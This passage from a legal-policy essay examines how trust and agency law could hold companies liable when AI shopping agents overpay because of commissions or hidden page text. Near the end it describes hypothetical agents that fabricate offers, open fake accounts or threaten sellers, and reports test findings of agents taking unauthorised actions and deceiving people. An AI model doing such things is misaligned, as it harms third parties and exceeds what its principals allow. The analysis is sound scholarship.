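Causation is also hard to establish along such a chain. The same bad purchase could result from too little testing, a risk the company knew about or a deliberate trade-off, and an outsider usually cannot tell which. Cheong and colleagues do not think the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' acts solves this. The rule depends on whether the employee acted within the scope of the job, and courts judge that partly by human failings and personal motives, which do not help in judging a language model. For example,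 drunkenness can fall within the scope of a seaman's job but not a truck driver's.

The Stanford brief puts the duty on companies. Liability can deter them because they have assets and reputations to lose. This works well when a company wrote the line about partner sellers or took the commission, but it still depends on someone discovering the breach.

The reply is weaker when no company wanted the agent to be disloyal. Suppose hidden text on the seller's page caused the agent to pay $450, even though the deployer had used the best available defences. Nobody in the chain gained anything, so a duty of loyalty adds little. A duty of care fits better, but AI agents do not yet have professional norms to be judged against. The norms courts apply to human agents developed over decades through licensing, malpractice cases and insurance.

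When several parties contribute to a loss, the difficulty of proving who caused it is a serious obstacle to claims for compensation. It is less of one to claims to recover profits, because a court can take the commission from whichever company received it.

Cheong and colleagues want companies held responsible, and recommend statutes that divide duties among the companies involved, as US law does for investment advisers, brokers and custodians. For claims brought after harm occurs, they support shifting the burden of proof when defendants control the evidence, along with rebuttable presumptions and strict liability for defined kinds of harm. They disagree with the Stanford group less about remedies than about whether "agent" is the right word.

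### Dividing the burden among companies

Suppose the deployer receives $15 of the seller's $20 commission, the company that supplies the search tool receives $5, and the developer receives nothing. The system prompt favours partners, and the tool lists them first.

If the user had to prove each company's share, each could blame the others. Trust law avoids this problem by making each trustee who is responsible for the same breach liable for the whole loss, so the beneficiary can collect from any of them. A trustee who did nothing has a poor defence. In Bahin v Hughes (1886), the English Court of Appeal refused to let a passive trustee pass the whole loss to the colleague who had chosen an unauthorised investment.

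A trustee who pays can claim contribution from the others. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee who acted in bad faith or was substantially more at fault loses this right, and a trustee who benefited from the breach cannot recover the amount of that benefit. A court applying similar principles to the $450 purchase might divide the $25 loss as follows.

| | Deployer | Tool supplier | Developer |
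|---|---|---|---|
| Commission received | $15 | $5 | $0 |
| Share of the other $5, by fault | $3 | $2 | $0 |
| Final cost | $18 | $7 | $0 |

The user would collect $25 from the deployer, which would then recover $7 from the tool supplier. If the supplier were bankrupt, the deployer, not the user, would bear that $7. If the court found that the deployer acted in bad faith, the deployer would bear the full $25. Nobody would go to court over $7, but if 10,000 users had the same loss, the deployer would have $70,000 to recover.

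A deployer would much prefer the rules on delegation. The Uniform Trust Code does not hold trustees liable for an agent's wrongdoing if they took reasonable care in choosing the agent, setting the terms of the delegation and reviewing the agent's work. English law is similar. A deployer could claim that it had picked a reputable search tool and checked it every year, leaving the user to pursue a company they had never heard of.

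Trust law limits delegation in ways that would help the user. English trustees generally cannot delegate decisions about who receives trust property. Brown, in *AI and trusteeship*, adds that delegates must be legal persons, so a trustee who uses AI remains responsible for the decision. By the same reasoning, a deployer could not blame the model as though it were a careless contractor. It seems sensible to apply the delegation rules to services such as hosting, and to impose joint liability for anything that affects the choice of seller.

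The draft AI AGENT Act does not settle whether the original provider stays liable for an authorised delegate's breaches. A search tool that only returns a list might not be a delegate, because the authority to buy stays with the agent.

If the burden of proof shifts, the deployer is the best company to bear it first. It deals with the user and writes the system prompt, and because it chooses its suppliers, it can require them to keep records. Davis Wright Tremaine already advises companies to cover logging and liability in their contracts with agent suppliers.

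But a start-up with ten employees cannot make a large developer open its training data. Once the deployer has produced everything it holds and identified which company holds the rest, that company should have to explain its own part. Lange (2026) reaches a similar position from business ethics in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, arguing that duties follow control and that companies sharing control also share the duties. A company that sets the goals of training would owe users loyalty in setting them, even if another company ran the service.

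### When nobody can meet the burden

Providers will object that a burden of proof nobody can meet amounts to strict liability, or liability without fault. They would be right if the law required them to prove an agent's true motive, because loyal providers would lose along with disloyal ones.

The objection fails if the provider only has to show that its search returned no cheaper identical offer, because it can do so by keeping the search results.

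A legislature might still choose strict liability openly, and for identical products the cost would be modest. In the earlier example with 10 million purchases, refunding all $5 million of overpayments would cost 50 cents per purchase. The provider could reduce that bill by making its agent take the lower price, without knowing why the model overpaid. Roll Call reports that Paul Ohm, the law professor at the September Senate hearing, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

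Strict liability would be much harder to justify for the hotels at $210 and $190, because even a perfectly loyal provider might have to pay every time it booked the partner, which would in effect tax partnerships.

The evidence required should also depend on the size of the sanction. An honest company can absorb a $25 refund or a lost commission when it cannot explain a purchase. But revoking a company's registration, or making it pay tens of thousands of dollars per user, should require positive evidence that it put its own interests first.

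### Arbitration, class waivers and liability caps

Many American consumer contracts contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The clause usually comes with a class waiver, which stops customers from combining their claims. Arbitration is mostly confidential, so when one user wins, the others may not find out.

AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011) involved a claim close in size to the user's $25. The Concepcions complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it advertised as free. Their contract required individual arbitration and waived class proceedings. The class waiver would have been unenforceable under California law, but the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 overrode that law. Justice Breyer asked in dissent what rational lawyer would take on a $30.22 claim.

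Two years later, in American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant, the Court enforced a class waiver even though proving one merchant's claim would have cost far more than the merchant could win. The user who must spend $400 on re-runs to recover $25 has the same problem.

The draft AI AGENT Act bans waivers of its duties, but the text published by the Office of Senator Mark Warner does not mention arbitration. The ban alone would probably not stop a provider from requiring users to arbitrate. In CompuCredit v. Greenwood (2012), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause even though the consumer statute at issue voided any waiver of consumers' rights. If Congress gave users a right to sue, it would have to expressly exclude compulsory arbitration and class waivers, as it did for sexual harassment claims in 2022.

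The ban would at least make anyone deciding what a user reasonably expected ignore terms of service that conflict with the duties.

If a provider caps its liability at what the user paid for the service in the past year, the user of a free agent gets nothing. The draft would probably void such a cap for breaches of the draft's own duties. Trust law also restricts clauses that protect the person who wrote them. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee who drafted such a clause must prove that it was fair and that the person creating the trust was adequately told about it, and no clause can excuse bad faith or reckless indifference.

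Other countries limit forced arbitration of small claims. In England, for example, a clause that requires a consumer to arbitrate a claim of £5,000 or less is not binding.

American lawyers have partly solved this problem by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers, as its own contracts required, which meant millions of dollars in fees. But the lawyers first have to find thousands of people with the same complaint, which is difficult when the commission is secret.

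Private arbitration clauses do not bind public agencies. In EEOC v. Waffle House (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency could seek compensation for an employee who had agreed to arbitrate.

### Enforcers for people who cannot sue

Trust law has long provided enforcers for beneficiaries who cannot act for themselves. A charitable trust to feed a city's poor has no particular beneficiary who can demand an account, so the state's attorney general can go to court on the public's behalf. Many states also require charities to file annual reports, so officials don't have to wait for a complaint.

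These powers can be considerable. In 2002 the trust that funds a Pennsylvania school for needy children planned to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. The attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block the sale because it could harm the local community, and the trust abandoned the plan. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that keeping the trust in control had cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. A public enforcer may therefore have interests of its own, just as a fiduciary may.

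State attorneys general would be well placed to enforce a loyalty duty for AI agents, since one investigation could cover every user in the state. The draft AI AGENT Act lets only the FTC enforce it, whereas the federal law on children's online privacy also lets state attorneys general sue. State attorneys general could still use their own states' consumer laws.

Courts can also appoint a guardian to represent a child or an incapacitated adult in a particular case. The Uniform Trust Code extends this to people who are unborn, unknown or impossible to find.

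The closest precedent for AI users is Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co. (1950). A New York bank had pooled 113 trusts, worth nearly $3 million in total, because they were too small to manage efficiently separately. The bank asked a court to approve its accounts. The court appointed one lawyer, Kenneth Mullane, for everyone with an interest in the income and another for everyone with an interest in the capital. These lawyers could examine the accounts for people whose individual stakes were too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

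A court could similarly appoint a lawyer each year for all users of a large shopping agent and give the lawyer access to the agent's system prompts and seller contracts. If the work cost $500,000 and the agent made 10 million purchases that year, that would be five cents per purchase.

The arrangement also risks barring claims that users do not know they have. Approval of the bank's accounts would have ended the beneficiaries' claims over its management, so Mullane objected that the bank had notified them only through a newspaper. The US Supreme Court agreed that the bank had to write to those whose addresses it knew. It reasoned that if most beneficiaries received notice, some would object and protect the rest. Users of a shopping agent are much less able to spot grounds for objection, so approval should bar only claims based on disclosed facts, as with a trustee's account.

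### Liability bills in Congress

Most AI liability proposals before Congress in late 2026 concern hacking, dangerous products or catastrophes. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Hawley had said that users would also be liable for deploying agents recklessly.

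Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* calls it draft legislation. Semafor's Nicholas Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A company whose systems an agent has damaged seems a more likely claimant than a shopper who overpaid.

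A group of senators has discussed a broader duty of care. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This resembles a duty to account, because the secretary would not have to show a breach first. But Stan (2026) notes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, it could stop a state from creating its own duty of loyalty for shopping agents.

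By contrast, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill from March would preserve the power of state attorneys general to enforce child-protection measures and to hold developers liable for defective designs, according to PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal ‘Framework’* (2026).

Of these proposals, only Warner's would clearly reach the $450 purchase. There is no sign that either chamber has passed any of them.

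### From platforms to agents

Scholars had a similar argument about social media and search companies. Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed more than a decade ago that these companies should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality towards their users. Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the idea in "A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries" (2019).

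Khan and Pozen argued that fiduciary duties to users would conflict with the duties directors owe to the company and its shareholders, because a platform that relies on targeted advertising makes money from conduct that a loyal fiduciary would avoid. They also doubted that courts could enforce such duties on behalf of so many users. They feared that the respectable fiduciary label would distract legislators from stronger measures, such as competition law or limits on the business model.

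Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that health care and finance companies also have shareholders, yet their duties to patients and clients sometimes come first. This answer addresses the legal conflict better than the commercial one. A provider that earns its money from subscriptions could obey a duty of loyalty without much trouble, but one that offers its agent for free and depends on secret commissions could not. Banning those commissions would be simpler than having courts review each purchase. The UK banned commissions to financial advisers on new retail investments from the end of 2012, and California forbids talent agents from sharing fees with the employers who hire their clients.

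Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, thinks the earlier proposal failed because platforms had no defined purpose, and users did not really delegate to them or become vulnerable by trusting them. All three conditions can be present when an AI system is sold as an adviser, therapist or agent. Marks would have courts examine how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself and how users rely on it. The duty would fall on the deployer, and courts could begin applying it without new legislation.

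This is more optimistic than the Stanford view. Courts can refuse to impose fiduciary duties, as the UK Supreme Court did with the car dealers in *Hopcraft*, although a shopping agent's provider is a better candidate. Somebody also has to bring the first case, which will probably involve a large loss from financial advice rather than an extra $25.

Companies would try to avoid the duty by denying that it exists. Cheong and colleagues want them to tell users plainly that an AI agent is not a fiduciary, which is accurate under current law. Marks would not let companies disclaim the duty in standard terms, and Lange notes that the law can hold a company to a role it has taken on in practice even if its contract denies that role. A disclaimer deserves some weight if it is a clear warning given before the user delegates a task, but not if it is a sentence on page 30 of the terms, especially if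 the company advertised the agent as "your personal shopper".

Lange's own theory covers assistants that people use over long periods, because it depends partly on reliance that builds up. Someone who used a shopping agent once might fall outside it, although a human agent sent on a single errand owes loyalty from the start. The theory is stricter about conflicts. A company must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must prevent the conflict from affecting its judgement, and if it can't do that either, it must stop the activity. A provider could eliminate the conflict in the $450 purchase by refusing the commission or crediting it to the user. Lange considers the conflict harder to remove when a company trains an assistant on the same engagement measures that earn it money.

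In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) suggest that outsiders can look at the pattern of errors to tell whether secrecy is hiding self-serving conduct. Strong disparities between social groups, or errors that mostly run in one direction, would create a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure, even where a company claimed trade secrets.

Their test is meant for decisions that should serve the public, but it suits shopping agents well. Suppose partners make 40% of the offers an agent sees, and the agent overpays for an identical item 1,000 times. If these are random mistakes, about 400 should benefit partners. If 900 do, the provider should have to open its records, though it might have an innocent explanation, such as partners delivering faster. An auditor with many users' records could also look for a gap between richer and poorer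 users, like the one in the flight experiment.

### Loyalty to the user and duties to everyone else

An agent willing to do anything for its user would be dangerous. Cheong and colleagues cite the idea of an "AI henchman" that ignores its provider's safety rules whenever its user wants. A shopping agent might invent a rival offer to push down a price, open fake accounts to get round a limit of one per customer or threaten a seller with bad reviews. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite an August 2026 report in which the UK AI Security Institute found agents already taking unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases, some of them attempts to deceive real people.

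Agency law has never required that kind of loyalty. Human agents only have to follow lawful instructions, and they are personally liable if they defraud someone for the principal's benefit. A statute could adopt the same limit and also protect safety rules that a provider applies to everyone. A provider should not be able to present a preference for its partners as a safety rule, so it would have to show what harm the rule prevents.

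Users can also have conflicting interests. If 10,000 people want the same item and a shop has only 100 at $425, no agent can get that price for everyone. Agency law generally requires an agent to get consent from all the principals before serving several with competing interests. Trust law is more practical here, because trustees often have many beneficiaries and must treat them impartially.

Brown gives the example of Lloyds Bank v Duker (1987), in which a beneficiary entitled to 46/80 of a block of shares in a company asked for the shares themselves. They would have given that beneficiary control of the company, making each one worth more than the shares left for the others. The court ordered all the shares to be sold so that everyone would get a fair part of the value.

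A provider could meet a similar duty by giving the 100 cheaper items to the users who asked first, but not by quietly reserving them for users on its most expensive plan. Some of the other 9,900 users would pay $450 without the provider having been disloyal to them, and it could prove this if its log recorded when the cheaper stock ran out.
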